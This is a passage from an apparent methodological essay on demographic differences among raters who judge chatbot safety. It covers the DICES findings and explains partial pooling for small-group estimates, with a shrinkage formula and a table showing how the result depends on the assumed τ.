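A small difference between group averages also produces larger relative differences at the extremes. Suppose a response seriously upsets anyone whose sensitivity is at least two standard deviations above the first group's average. It would upset 2.3% of the first group. If the second group is more sensitive by a *d* of 0.2, the response would upset 3.6% of that group, which is more than 1.5 times the first group's share.

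Groups may also differ mainly on a few subjects, in which case γ in the variance formula matters more than α. In the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree", which the researchers chose as an illustration, the gap between Black and white raters explains about 12% of the variance in whether they called it unsafe. The researchers also estimate that Indigenous raters' chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extremely harmful ones, while white raters' chance rose by only 11 points. An overall average would hide this kind of difference, but the estimate is based on just ten Indigenous raters.

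Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend using demographic categories to define and audit a population, not to assume that a group has one viewpoint. This seems right, because an audit can show that a chatbot serves one group badly even if the best way to serve its members is to learn what each of them wants.

### Estimating small groups by partial pooling

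Such an audit needs estimates for small groups, whose averages are noisy. Using each group's own average takes the noise at face value, while treating everyone as one population erases any real difference. Partial pooling, the shrinking of group estimates that Petrova and colleagues used for HUMAINE, is a compromise between the two:

$$\hat{\alpha}_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g} \times (\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})$$

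Here σ is the standard deviation between raters, *n* is the number of raters in the group, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that partial pooling works well for modelling individual annotators.

The estimated difference after partial pooling depends heavily on τ. The table shows this estimate for a group whose average score is 10 points above everyone else's when σ is 12, as in PRISM-X.

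| Raters in the group | τ = 1 point | τ = 2 points | τ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| 400 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

An analyst can estimate τ from the data, but most studies have too few groups for a good estimate. Even if an analyst knew four groups' true averages exactly and found a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 1.1 to 7.5. Across that interval, the estimated difference for the group of ten raters ranges from 0.8 to 7.9 points, so the analyst's prior assumption about τ often determines the result.

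A model described as "multilevel" may still do little to pool the groups. Homan and colleagues pooled raters and conversations, but gave the demographic effects such weak priors that they were hardly pooled. They describe a large difference between white raters and an "Other" category as robust, though that category contained just seven people. If the true ethnic differences had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the model's scale, partial pooling would shrink that estimate from 0.96 to about 0.2.

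Shrinking estimates reduces the average error across all groups, but it can hide a real difference in a small group because it pulls that group's estimate towards an average that mostly reflects the majority. Analysts can show how much this matters by reporting the estimate for several values of τ. If the estimate changes as much as it does for ten raters in the table, the remedy is to recruit more raters from that group.
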